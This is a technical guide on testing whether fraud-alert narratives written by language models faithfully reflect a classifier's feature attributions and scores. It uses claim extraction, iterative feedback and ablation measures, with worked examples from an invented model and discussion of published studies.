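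Attributions can differ between retrained models and still be correct. Suppose new devices and new payees nearly always occur together in the training data. One training run might produce the invented formula, and another might produce a model that adds 3 for a new device and ignores the payee. Both would give the invented payment a score of 0.881. With no warning signs in the reference, the attributions for D and P would be 1.5 each under the first model, but 3 and 0 under the second. Each set is faithful only to its own model, so the bank should record the model version with every narrative and never reuse an old explanation for a new version.

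### Do other explainers agree?

The remaining check is to explain the same scores with a different method. Uddin and Aziz applied two SHAP methods to their LSTM, and the resulting feature rankings had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A bank with this result would have to find out which method, if either, to trust.

*Trust Triangle* (2026), published in MDPI's journal *AI*, builds this comparison into a system for explaining card fraud. The system combines SHAP with Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's output as the inputs move from a reference to their actual values, and a perturbation method, which changes features and records the effect. The fraud detector, which uses seven features, is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal transactions and treats a large reproduction error as a sign of fraud. The paper reports "strong consensus"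 among the three methods, with an average score of 0.7024 across two kinds of rank correlation.

The methods appear to agree less in the published results. For the distance from the previous transaction, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both gave a positive score and ranked the feature first, but the perturbation method gave a negative score and ranked it last. The paper describes these as complementary signals rather than a contradiction. Applying the formula to the published scores reproduces 0.7024 if the signs are dropped, but gives almost 0 if they are kept, as they are in the paper's own ranks. Ignoring signs is reasonable for measuring the size of an effect, but a narrative also has to include whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and the three methods did not agree on that.

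*Trust Triangle* adds a "validity test", which gives more weight to features whose reproduction errors differ between frauds and normal transactions. This ties the explanation to the fraud labels, but as Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies, whether a transaction was fraudulent cannot show what drove the model's output. Reweighting the attributions this way may move them further from the detector's behaviour.

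Two methods can agree completely and still give unfaithful attributions, because both may use the same unsuitable reference, explain the same outdated model or rely on the same impossible combinations of features. For example, if both compared the invented payment with payments that already had the high-risk code, both would give the code an attribution of 0.

Disagreement between methods is just as hard to interpret. A method that resets one feature of the invented payment at a time gives the new device 0, because the new payee alone keeps the log-odds up. SHAP gives it 1.5. Both answers are accurate, since the first method measures the effect of adding the device after all the other features, while SHAP averages that effect over every order in which the features could be added.

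Comparing an explanation with a simpler model doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Psychoula and colleagues treated the weights of a logistic regression as the ground truth. Eight of the regression's top ten features were also in SHAP's top ten, and seven were in the top ten from LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. But the weights describe how the logistic regression works in general, not why another model gave one transaction a high score. It is best to use agreement between explainers to decide where to look, and to send disagreements to a person who can inspect the references and rescore the case.

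### Features with no plain meaning

Attributions can pass all these checks and still contain nothing that the language model can accurately put into words. Uddin and Aziz also tested a graph neural network, which links transactions that share a card or a merchant group. The network condenses each transaction and its neighbours into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers that it learns during training. The SHAP values explain how these 64 numbers affect the score. Their ranking was perfectly stable, with a Kendall's W of 1.000, but the numbers have no names that the language model could use in an explanation.

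Uddin and Aziz suggest correlating the embedding numbers with the original features, and they acknowledge that this is indirect. It is also risky in a narrative, because a number that correlates with the payment amount may affect the score through something else. The correlation therefore doesn't justify writing that "the amount raised the score".

Anonymised features cause a similar problem. In the IEEE-CIS data, features M1 to M9 record whether details such as names and addresses match, but the data's providers could not explain all the features because of security terms. Psychoula and colleagues kept only 24 of the 433 features, choosing ones with some description.

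Counts and averages over a network are easier to describe. If a feature counts the accounts that have used a device in the past month, the narrative can include the count and the fact that it raised the score. It cannot include a claim that the other accounts are fraudulent or form a ring, unless the bank has separate evidence for that.

The narrative can report an embedding's total attribution, summed over all its numbers: "Most of the increase came from the model's summary of how this payment is linked to others. The summary does not identify a particular link." An analyst may find this unsatisfying, but leaving it out would be misleading. If the embedding contributed +4 and the amount +0.5, a narrative that mentioned only the amount would match one row of the table but misstate the main reason for the alert.

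## Comparing the text with the attributions

Once the attributions have passed these checks, the tester can compare the narrative with them. The comparison requires the narrative, the payment's feature values and every feature's attribution, but not the classifier, so it measures only how well the narrative agrees with the attributions.

### From sentences to claims

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues published the basic procedure in December 2024, and He and Martens later built on it. A language model, the extractor, reads the narrative and a list of the classifier's features with their descriptions. For each feature it finds in the narrative, it returns the feature's rank in importance, whether the feature raised or lowered the classifier's output, and the feature's value if the text gives a number. The extractor does not receive the attributions, so they cannot influence its answers. An ordinary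 program then compares those answers with the attribution table.

The night-time narrative reads: "An unusually large payment was sent at night from a new device." It offers all three facts as reasons for a high score, so it implies that each one raised the score. It does not rank them explicitly, so the order of mention has to serve as the ranking. With a payment with no warning signs as the reference, the comparison looks like this:

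| Phrase | Feature | Value | Direction | Rank in the text | Attribution | Rank in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unusually large" | A | correct | correct | 1 | +1 | 4 |
| "at night" | N | correct | wrong | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| "new device" | D | correct | correct | 3 | +1.5 | 2–3 (tied) |
| none | R | – | – | – | +3 | 1 |
| none | P | – | – | – | +1.5 | 2–3 (tied) |

The narrative gets all three values right, two of the three directions and one of the three ranks, if either place counts as correct for tied features. The program also needs a rule for features with no effect, because the extractor can return only "raised" or "lowered". Here, the program marks any claimed direction as wrong if the attribution is 0. With a real classifier, the bank would have to decide how small an attribution must be to count as zero.

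The narrative omits the features in the last two rows. The attributions of all five features add up to 7, and the three named features account for only 2.5. The bank-code narrative also names three features, but they account for 6 of the 7, and their values, directions and ranks are all correct.

Published accuracy scores can miss omissions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues calculate accuracy only over the features that the extractor found, excluding any that are not inputs to the classifier. This works in their study because the prompt specifies the four features that the language model must cover. In a bank, the one-line narrative "The receiving bank carries a high-risk code" would score 100% on values, directions and ranks while leaving out more than half of the total attribution. A false claim that the customer had recently changed her address would not affect the score, because the invented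 model has no such feature. The tester should therefore also report the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that the named features cover, and list every claim that matches no feature.

Some unmatched claims are general knowledge, such as a remark that thieves prefer to act at night. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to screen these automatically using perplexity, which measures how unlikely a sentence is under a language model. When they made 47 such statements unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it did not rise consistently in narratives written from reversed tables, probably because the language models had generated plausible-sounding reasons for the false effects. He and Martens also found perplexity uninformative and dropped it, so for now a person has to read these claims.

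### How reliable is the extractor?

The extractor can misread a narrative, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their extractor, GPT-4o, on two sets of 60 narratives. For one set, they shuffled the attributions among the four features in each table before a language model wrote the narratives, then compared the extracted claims with the original tables. The comparison found at least one wrong rank or direction in all 60 narratives.

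This was an easy test. Randomly shuffling four values moves three of them on average, so most of these narratives probably contained several errors, and the extractor had to catch only one in each. A bank is more likely to see a narrative with a single wrong direction. Even for errors this obvious, catching 60 out of 60 is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%.

The researchers wrote the other 60 narratives themselves, from unaltered tables, to see how often the extractor raised false alarms. The comparison flagged eight. Seven of these contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to convey a rank or direction, and one was a false alarm. The researchers assumed the remaining 52 were correct, which gives one false alarm in 53 correct narratives. They did not measure how many subtle errors the extractor missed in those 52.

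People also make mistakes when they write from a table. In the researchers' own narratives, 93–95% of feature values were correct, compared with 96–100% in those written by the four language models.

The instructions to the writing model made a larger difference. With a detailed prompt that told it to convey each feature's rank and direction, rank accuracy was 82–93% and direction accuracy 96–99%. With a short prompt containing the same data, rank accuracy fell to 64–80% and direction accuracy to 77–92%. Some of the difference may reflect clearer wording rather than fewer false statements, because the comparison counts an unclear rank or direction as an error.

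Scoring the similarity of whole texts is a poor substitute for extracting claims. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared each generated narrative with a human-written one for the same case, using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. The average similarity was about 0.92–0.93, where 1 means identical. Reversing the order and signs of the attributions in the prompt lowered the average by about 0.01 or less, because the narratives still mentioned the same features.

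### Did the writer have the attributions?

The errors a tester should expect depend on whether the language model was given the attributions or had to estimate them. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both situations on consumer loans in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model with 24 features to predict default, then asked three language models to rank the features behind 500 predictions from each classifier.

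When the prompt listed the features in order of importance and told the language models to copy the list, they made one mistake in 3,000 outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in the name of a feature that counts late payments. This is good evidence that language models can copy a ranking, but little evidence about how accurately they write narratives. The outputs contained no sentences or directions of effect, and the prompt gave no feature values that might have led the models to rely on general knowledge instead.

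The results were much worse when the language models saw the borrower's details and the predicted probability but no ranking. When asked for the four most important features, they named 6–23% of the correct ones on average, depending on the language model and the classifier. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would give about 17%, and three of the six averages were below that. None of the 2,994 valid answers contained all four correct features. With two worked examples in the prompt, the averages rose to 18–52%, but only 21 of 3,000 answers were completely correct.

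Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about credit risk. A tester should therefore read the prompt before extracting any claims. If the prompt contains only the transaction and the fraud score, the narrative is the language model's guess about the classifier, though newer models may guess better. Editing the narrative will not make it a reliable account.

### Sending the errors back

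If the language model does have the attributions, the bank can send it a list of its errors and ask for a corrected narrative. In March 2026, He and Martens tested this on 100 cases from five public datasets, none about fraud. They started with narratives by an older DeepSeek model, choosing the worst of four sets to leave room for improvement. The narratives stated 90.0% of ranks, 95.8% of directions and 99.0% of values correctly, but 31 of the 100 contained at least one error. A bank should therefore count the narratives that contain errors as well as measure average accuracy per feature.

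In the simplest version of the system, the feedback identifies only which feature has an error and whether the error is in its rank, direction or value. Other versions add specific corrections from the attribution table, and some also include style advice from the same language model in a separate role. The table shows the results after two rewrites. The rank accuracy is for the version in which a rule-based program writes the specific corrections.

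| Language model | Rank accuracy at the start, after one rewrite and after two | Narratives still flagged: error report only | Specific corrections | Corrections and style advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5% → 96.0% → 96.0% | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 88.5% → 95.7% → 96.8% | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.2% → 97.0% → 97.8% | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.7% → 95.5% → 98.0% | 21 | 5 | 41 |
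| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% → 91.2% → 93.0% | 23 | 12 | 35 |

The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simple error report, which reduced the number of flagged narratives from 30 to 6 and then to 3. He and Martens think that Claude and GPT-5 could find the right answer in the original prompt by themselves, whereas the other models needed specific corrections. Most of the improvement came from the first rewrite. The models could make up to nine rewrites, but those after the second helped little, except for Llama, which took six to reach its best result.

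With the advice on style, the rank accuracy of Mistral's narratives fell from 90.3% to 77.0%. In one case, the advice was to move a sentence about instalment plans to group all the favourable factors, which would have broken the order of importance. The bank should compare the final text with the attributions, after any editing for style.

Longer narratives were also harder to get right. When He and Martens raised the number of features from four to eight, the initial rank accuracy was 66–78% and rose to 80–97% after two rewrites. Naming fewer features makes errors less likely but leaves more of the score unexplained.

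All five language models started with the same 100 narratives, but the initial rank accuracy in the table ranges from 84.7% to 91.2% because each model did its own extraction. After nine rewrites, 27 narratives across the five models were still flagged. He and Martens traced 23 of these to extraction mistakes rather than errors in the text.

All five models then extracted the claims and voted. Voting reduced the number of flagged narratives in most versions of the system, but the number rose from 5 to 9 in the version with DeepSeek and specific corrections from a language model. DeepSeek was the best extractor on the difficult cases, but the weaker models could outvote it, so a bank may do better with one good extractor than with a vote.

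He and Martens examined only false alarms, not errors that the extractor had missed. Missed errors are a particular concern here because the system stops rewriting as soon as the extractor finds nothing wrong, so a false statement that the extractor misreads as correct will get through. The bank should check the final narratives with a different extractor and have a person read a sample.

### Vague wording and merged features

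Many of the extraction mistakes involved wording that would puzzle a person too. In one football narrative, ball possession "slightly" improved a team's chances and attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost. Neither word is clearly stronger, so a reader can't tell which feature mattered more. In another version of the system, Claude called possession the "second most impactful" factor and attempts the third most important. The extractor read these ranks correctly, and a bank can require explanations to state ranks explicitly in this way.

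Order and emphasis may also conflict. One narrative listed four features in the right order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The extractor detected the problem, but the writing model received feedback to reorder sentences that were already in order and to change nothing else, so the error remained.

If a narrative describes a value as "high" or "many", the extractor returns no number. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave such cases out of the value score, while He and Martens count them as correct. Either way, a narrative can have no value errors because it gives no numbers, so the tester should report how many values the narrative states as well as how many of them are right.

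A phrase may also cover several features. "The payment went from a new device to a new payee" could count as two reasons, each with an attribution of 1.5, or as one reason with an attribution of 3. Combining them makes them tie with the bank code instead of ranking below it. Geng and colleagues had a similar problem with home ownership, which their classifiers received as four separate columns. They added the four attributions before ranking the features.

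Adding attributions works well when the columns are parts of one answer, but it can hide effects that offset each other. The classifier that Dou and Cao used has separate features for a customer's average spending over one day and over seven days. If one had an attribution of +2 and the other −1.5, "recent spending" would appear to have a small effect of +0.5, although both features mattered. The bank should decide which features a phrase may combine before it tests any narratives, so that nobody can choose a grouping to make a particular narrative correct.

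Some studies skip extraction and ask a language model to mark the narrative against a rubric. He and Martens chose not to judge writing quality this way because the marks depend heavily on the prompt and can be inconsistent. A mark is also hard to act on, since four out of five for accuracy could mean that the narrative rounded a number badly or gave a false reason for the alert.

### Checking sums and sources

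A stricter format leaves less to interpretation. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small language model to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of going to college and to explain each estimate. The explanation rests on a list of contributions that starts from the average effect and ends with a remainder for everything not named. For one student, the sum is:

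0.2289 (average effect) − 0.0340 (five named contributions together) + 0.0201 (remainder) = 0.2150 (estimate)

A program checks that the terms add up, that the text gives the value and signed contribution of each named feature, and that every number in the text comes from the list. On data from a national survey of students, 98.8% of the narratives passed, and none contained made-up numbers.

The remainder is especially useful for finding omissions. In the invented model, the sum for the night-time narrative is:

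−5 + 1 (amount) + 0 (night-time) + 1.5 (device) + 4.5 (remainder) = 2

The remainder is larger than the contributions of the three named features combined. For the bank-code narrative, it is only 1. Both sums are correct because the remainder is whatever is needed to reach the total, so the bank also has to limit the size of the remainder. Pan and colleagues name features in order of contribution until they cover 90% of the total attribution, up to a maximum of five. Even the bank-code narrative covers only 86%, so under that rule it would have to mention the amount.

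They also limit the writing model to a short list of general statements derived from the fitted model, for example that students with lower mathematics achievement tend to benefit more. A bank could do the same for fraud by allowing statements about how the classifier usually treats a bank code but not claims about how thieves behave.

Dou and Cao instead safeguard their explanations of fraud scores by giving each piece of evidence an identifier, which the language model must cite when it makes a claim. A program checks the citations and the format, including whether the text states its limitations and correctly labels how each feature's effect compares with the classifier's general behaviour. If the text fails, the language model gets a list of the errors and one chance to revise it. In a separate test on three transactions, the program accepted 39 supported statements that cited 72 pieces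 of evidence and rejected deliberately incorrect ones.

Identifiers make unsupported claims easy to find, but the program must still check what kind of evidence a claim cites. A genuine record of the payment's time, for example, cannot support the claim that night-time raised the score. For claims about the classifier, the bank should accept only citations to the attributions.

### Perfect agreement with a wrong table

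None of these methods can detect an error in the attributions, because they all treat the table as correct. Suppose the bank used the conditional reference from the earlier example, in which past payments made at night always went to banks with a high-risk code. Night-time would have an attribution of +0.75 instead of 0, and the unchanged night-time narrative would match the table on all three directions.

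Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations where they knew the true effects. When they trained the small language model on those effects, it ranked the important variables correctly. When they used estimates from a realistic statistical model instead, almost all the remaining error came from the estimates. The language model reproduced that error in equally fluent prose, so the quality of the narratives did not indicate whether the underlying numbers were right.

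A perfect result therefore shows that the text agrees with the attributions, but not that it is faithful to the classifier, unless the attributions are faithful too. To find the error in the night-time narrative, the tester would have to rescore the payment with the time changed to noon.

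## Removing the features the text names

Changing the time to noon leaves the invented payment's fraud score at 0.881, so night-time did not raise it. Most narratives name several features, so the tester also needs to know how much of the score those features account for together. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the named features with reference values and scores the case again. If the narrative names what drove the score, the score should fall substantially. The new score comes from the classifier, so an error in the attribution table cannot make an unfaithful narrative pass.

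### Running the test

The tester first matches each reason in the text to columns in the classifier's input. "A new device" matches column D in the invented model, but "recent spending" may match several columns in a real one, and the tester has to ablate all of them. The tester cannot test a reason that matches no column, such as "the payment looked out of character", and should list it separately.

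The next step is to choose replacement values, because a fraud classifier needs a value in every column and can't answer "unknown". When the input is text, a tester can simply black out words. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) had language models list the words they needed to classify a passage. They then redacted those words and asked for the classification again in a new session, with "unknown" as a possible answer.

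In the invented model, every removed feature can simply be set to 0. With a real classifier, the tester can use a marginal reference, replacing the removed features with values from past legitimate payments. Each time, all the replacement values should come from the same payment, so that they are at least consistent with one another.

The tester then replaces all the named features at once and rescores the payment with the model version that raised the alert. A single drop in the score means little by itself, so the tester compares it with the drops from replacing other sets of features.

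### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two measures of this kind come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the named features)

Here f(x) is the fraud score of payment x, and every omitted feature takes its reference value. High comprehensiveness means the score depended on the named features. Low sufficiency means the named features alone produce most of the score.

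The name "sufficiency" is confusing for a measure that improves as it falls. Some researchers instead define sufficiency as the score that remains when only the named features are kept, so higher is better. Uddin and Aziz use a version of this second definition in their fraud study. A bank must state which definition it uses, since a sufficiency of 0.15 is good under the first and bad under the second.

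The names of the measures vary too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity". *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) calls its pair of measures Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻, and ignores whether the prediction rose or fell. Ignoring the direction is a poor choice for fraud narratives, because a narrative that gives reasons for a high score is wrong if the score rises when those features are removed. The tester should therefore keep the sign of the change.

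For the night-time narrative, the tester sets A, N and D to 0. The payee is still new and the bank code is still high-risk, so the log-odds are −5 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 1. For the bank-code narrative, the tester sets R, D and P to 0. Only the large amount is left, so the log-odds are −5 + 1 = −4.

| | Night-time narrative (A, N, D) | Bank-code narrative (R, D, P) |
|---|---|---|
| Original fraud score | 0.881 | 0.881 |
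| Score with the named features ablated | 0.731 | 0.018 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.150 | 0.863 |
| Score with only the named features kept | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Sufficiency, as score lost | 0.612 | 0.150 |

The payment would still cross the alert threshold without any of the reasons in the night-time narrative, and those reasons alone would not have triggered an alert. The reasons in the bank-code narrative would have triggered an alert on their own, and the payment would fall below the threshold without them.

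### Comparing the fall with other sets of features

A fall of 0.150 might be respectable if no three features could do better. In the invented model, the tester can check all ten sets of three:

| Features ablated | Score afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| A, N, D or A, N, P | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| R, N, D or R, N, P or D, P, N | 0.269 | 0.612 |
| A, R, N or A, R, D or A, R, P or A, D, P | 0.119 | 0.762 |
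| R, D, P | 0.018 | 0.863 |

Removing a set of three features lowers the score by about 0.60 on average, four times the fall for the set named in the night-time narrative. Three features picked at random would probably have explained the score better. Eight of the ten sets bring the payment below the threshold when removed, and the narrative's set is one of the two that don't. The narrative's set also does worse than average in the keep-only test, retaining a score of 0.269 compared with an average of 0.51.

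Real classifiers have too many features to test every set. OCBC's 280 features make about 3.6 million sets of three, so a tester has to draw a random sample. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings for each of their datasets. In one of them, e-SNLI, a model judges how two sentences relate. Keeping only the words with the most attention (a weight inside the model) lowered the predicted probability by 0.583 on average, while keeping randomly chosen words lowered it by only 0.487. Without the random rankings, the researchers could not have known that 0.583 was a bad result. When they removed the words instead, the attention weights looked slightly better than random.

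Ten random sets are still common. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses ten of equal size as a baseline when it removes components from inside a language model, and describes such a baseline as recommended practice. Ten sets are enough for an average over many cases but give weak evidence about a single alert, because a set with no special influence would beat all ten about once in 11 attempts. Rescoring a payment with a tree-based model takes little time, so a bank can use hundreds of random sets.

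Random sets are also easy to beat in a large model, because most of the 280 features probably have little effect on any one score. A narrative could therefore beat nearly every random set while leaving out the main reason for the alert. To catch such omissions, the tester should also ablate the unnamed features with the largest attributions. For the night-time narrative, the bank code has the largest, and ablating it alone lowers the score by 0.612, about four times as much as ablating all three named features.

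### Deletion curves

The tester can also remove the named features one after another, in the order of importance that the text gives, and plot the score after each step. The average fall along this deletion curve is:

average fall = (1/K) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the first k named features) ], for k = 1 to K

K is the number of named features. Researchers call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Versions differ in when they stop removing features. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and *CID* (2025) removes the features of tabular medical data in sequence.

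The night-time narrative lists A, N and D. Removing A lowers the score by 0.150, and then removing N and D changes nothing further, so the average cumulative fall over the three steps is 0.150. For the bank-code narrative, the cumulative falls are 0.612, 0.612 and 0.863, an average of 0.696. If it had listed the same features in the order D, P, R, the average would have been 0.492. A deletion curve therefore tests the order of the features as well as the choice, and a bank should use it only if its narratives claim to rank them.

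A bank cannot use these averages to compare two classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two simple additive models with four features each. With perfectly correct attributions, one model gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and the other 0.90, only because the second relies mainly on one feature. The paper reports the same problem in real text classifiers. On one dataset, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

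Edin and colleagues suggest rescaling each result between the worst and best possible for that model and input. They find these limits by searching through the possible orders of removal, using a faster approximate search for long inputs. The same rescaling works for sets of three features. For the invented payment, removing three features lowers the model's output by between 0.150 and 0.863. The night-time narrative has the smallest fall and gets 0, the bank-code narrative has the largest and gets 1, and an average random set gets 0.64.

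### Features that cover for each other

In the invented payment, either the new device or the new payee is enough to keep the score high. Ablating either one alone leaves the score at 0.881, but ablating both lowers it to 0.269. A tester who removed one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered and would treat them the same as night-time, which has no effect.

This also distorts tests of attributions. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure called Faithfulness Estimate, which ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how well attributions match the changes in the prediction when features are changed. If a tester resets the features of the invented payment one by one and correlates the changes in log-odds with the correct Shapley values, the result is only 0.78. This is because D and P have Shapley values of 1.5 each,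 but resetting either one alone doesn't change the log-odds.

Ablating both features together solves the problem only if the narrative names both. A narrative that cited only the new device would have a comprehensiveness of 0, even though the device has an attribution of +1.5. Low comprehensiveness can mean either that the named features had no influence or that other features compensated for their removal.

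The keep-only test can show that a new device (D) influences the score and night-time does not. Starting from a payment with no warning signs, a new device raises the score from 0.007 to 0.119, while night-time leaves it unchanged. A tester can check each feature a narrative names by running both tests with the feature on the list and again with it left off. Ablation will reveal D's influence if the list includes P, the feature that can stand in for it, and the keep-only test will reveal it if the list omits P. Night-time changes neither result on any list, so the tester can safely call it a false reason. Real classifiers may contain more complicated interactions that hide a feature's influence from both tests, but fraud teams will most often meet pairs of features that stand in for each other, because so many of their columns measure nearly the same thing.

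### Altered payments that could never occur

The oldest objection to ablation is that it can create impossible payments, as can some of the references used to compute Shapley values. The score may then fall because the input is impossible rather than because the removed features were important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unfamiliar inputs can lower accuracy in image recognition. Their model classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant value. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first model's accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

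One proposed remedy is to remove the features that an explanation identifies as important from all the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. In one test, only four of 16 features carried information, and the worst possible ranking put the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look informative, but with retraining it held until the removal reached the four useful features.

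However, retraining tests a new model, while the bank is asking about the one that raised the alert. In the earlier example, a classifier relies on the device and ignores the payee because the two nearly always occur together. If the tester removes the device column and retrains, the new classifier will learn to use the payee instead and perform just as well. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the device had no influence on the original classifier.

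Song, Cha and Seo (2023) reported another weakness in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed attribution maps for images in ways that could not add information about the model, yet the scores often improved. The benchmark tended to favour blurry maps. *Smaller is Better* (2025) describes the same pattern in ROAD, a variant that avoids retraining by replacing removed pixels with estimated values. Blurriness has no obvious counterpart in a table of payments, but the result is a reason not to treat retraining tests as conclusive.

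Retraining is more useful for creating a case with a known answer. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) removes the most important feature from each of three tabular datasets and retrains the classifiers. In the German Credit data, this feature is the loan amount. A language model will still treat the loan amount as relevant, but the new classifier cannot use it, so any explanation that names it as a reason is wrong. A bank could do the same with the device column to see whether its narratives still cite new devices as a reason.

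For ordinary alerts, better replacement values are more practical. Three columns copied from one real payment distort the alert less than three averages do, and the tester can discard combinations that have never occurred. The keep-only test replaces 277 of 280 features, but if all 277 values come from the same honest payment, the result is that payment with three columns changed. Random sets also help, because they show how far the score falls when the tester changes any three columns. They cannot correct for a combination that is absurd only because of the particular features named.

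### Columns calculated from other columns

A fraud classifier often receives the same fact in several forms. Uddin and Aziz, for example, added a column to their data for the amount of a transaction relative to the account's seven-day average. If a tester lowers the amount but leaves that ratio alone, the input still shows that the payment was unusually large, and the amount will seem less important than it is. Sharma had to remove the balances from the PaySim data for the same reason.

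The tester should therefore change the underlying fact and let the bank's software recalculate every column that depends on it. This will sometimes alter columns the narrative did not mention, which is reasonable if a reader would take the narrative's wording to include them. For example, "unusually large" only makes sense in comparison with the customer's other payments.

Some facts feed so many columns that recalculating those columns changes half the input. The tester then learns little from ablation about any one reason and can only report the effect of the whole group. The tester should draw the random sets from groups as well, because otherwise the test will compare removing a dozen columns with removing three.

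### Scores near 0 or 1

The fall in probability, like an attribution, depends on the starting score. Ablating a feature that contributes 3 to the log-odds lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.269 for the invented payment, but only from 0.999 to 0.982 for a payment that starts with log-odds of 7. A bank that ranked its narratives by the fall in probability would therefore rank those for its most certain alerts lowest.

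The tester can avoid this by also reporting the change in log-odds. For the invented payment, the change is 1 for the night-time narrative, 6 for the bank-code narrative and 3.3 for the average set of three.

When scores are very low, a small absolute fall can be a large relative one. Abolfadl's threshold for instant payments was about 0.0004, so an alert there might have a score of 0.001. If removing the named features lowered that to 0.0002, the score would fall by only 0.0008, but this is 80% of its original value. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall by the original probability, which would give 0.8 here.

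The original formulas from DeYoung and colleagues measure the probability of the class that the model predicts. For a payment with a fraud score of 0.001, standard software would take that class to be "honest", so the test would measure what made the payment look innocent. A bank should always measure the fraud score instead.

### Longer lists score better

A narrative that named all five features of the invented payment would have the highest possible comprehensiveness, 0.874, with no loss in sufficiency. But the analyst couldn't learn from it which features mattered, and one of its five reasons would be false.

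Comparing each list with random sets of the same length removes most of this advantage. If the bank-code narrative also mentioned night-time, its comprehensiveness would stay at 0.863, but the average fall for random sets would rise from 0.604 with three features to 0.804 with four. The narrative's lead over a random set would shrink from 0.26 to 0.06. The bank should fix the maximum number of reasons before testing, and compare language models only on narratives of equal length.

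This still does not identify the false reason. The whole list can score high even if one feature named on it is useless, so the tester has to leave out each name in turn, as described above.

### Using the same reference twice

The attributions and the ablation test both need reference values, and using the same ones for both makes the test partly circular. If the bank's reference payment already has a high-risk bank code, the code's attribution is 0, and a narrative written from the table would name the device, the payee and the amount. An ablation test with the same reference also leaves the code unchanged. The score falls by 0.762 for this narrative and by 0.612 for the one that names the bank code, so the narrative that omits the code would do better on the test. With no warning signs in the reference, the score falls by 0.863 for the narrative that names the code and by 0.762 for the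 other, so the ranking is reversed.

One argument for using the same reference in the attribution method and the test is that the attribution is then checked against the comparison it was based on. Following earlier advice, Edin and colleagues replaced words with the same placeholder in the test as in several of their attribution methods. Such a test can still reveal a poor estimate or an outdated model version, because the classifier has to score the altered case again, but it can't reveal a badly chosen reference.

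The test is therefore worth running twice, once with the reference given in the narrative and once with legitimate payments that were not used to compute the attributions. If the narrative passes only the first time, its reasons hold only for comparisons with the original reference, and the text must specify that.

### An erratic result from a fraud study

Uddin and Aziz are among the few who have applied both measures to fraud models. They tested an LSTM, XGBoost and a graph neural network (GNN) on the IEEE-CIS card transactions, and either removed the top 5, 10 or 15 features according to SHAP or kept only those. For the LSTM and XGBoost, they measured the effect on AUC, the probability that a model scores a random fraud above a random legitimate transaction (0.5 is no better than guessing). For the GNN, they measured the change in the predicted probability.

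| Model | Measure | 5 features | 10 features | 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Sufficiency (retained) | 0.4949 | −0.0014 | 0.6498 |
| LSTM | Comprehensiveness | 0.5532 | 0.0672 | 0.1333 |
| XGBoost | Sufficiency (retained) | 0.5000 | 0.5011 | 0.5108 |
| XGBoost | Comprehensiveness | 0.1933 | 0.2595 | 0.2877 |
| GNN | Sufficiency (retained) | 0.0587 | 0.0606 | 0.0581 |
| GNN | Comprehensiveness | 0.0610 | 0.0991 | 0.1043 |

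Comprehensiveness for the XGBoost model rises steadily as more features are removed, as it should. This is reasonable evidence that the features with the largest SHAP values matter to the model overall.

The LSTM figures are hard to believe. Removing five features lowered the AUC by 0.5532, so even a model with a perfect starting AUC of 1 would have ended up below 0.45, worse than guessing. Removing ten features, which would include those five, lowered it by only 0.0672. Interactions between features or inputs unlike any the network saw in training could in principle produce this, but a calculation error would be a simpler explanation.

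The sufficiency of −0.0014 is also a problem, because an AUC cannot be negative. The figure might be the share of better-than-chance performance that the model retained. But then 0.4949 would mean that the LSTM kept about half of this performance with five features, whereas Uddin and Aziz describe the result as near chance. They do not describe XGBoost's 0.5000 that way, and conclude that its explanations are highly faithful. This is inconsistent, because the two scores are almost the same.

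Uddin and Aziz warn against comparing the GNN with the other two models, because its test removed some of the 64 numbers in an embedding rather than features of the transaction. They report no comparison with randomly chosen removals for any of the models, so readers can't tell whether 0.1933 is a large drop for removing five of more than 400 features.

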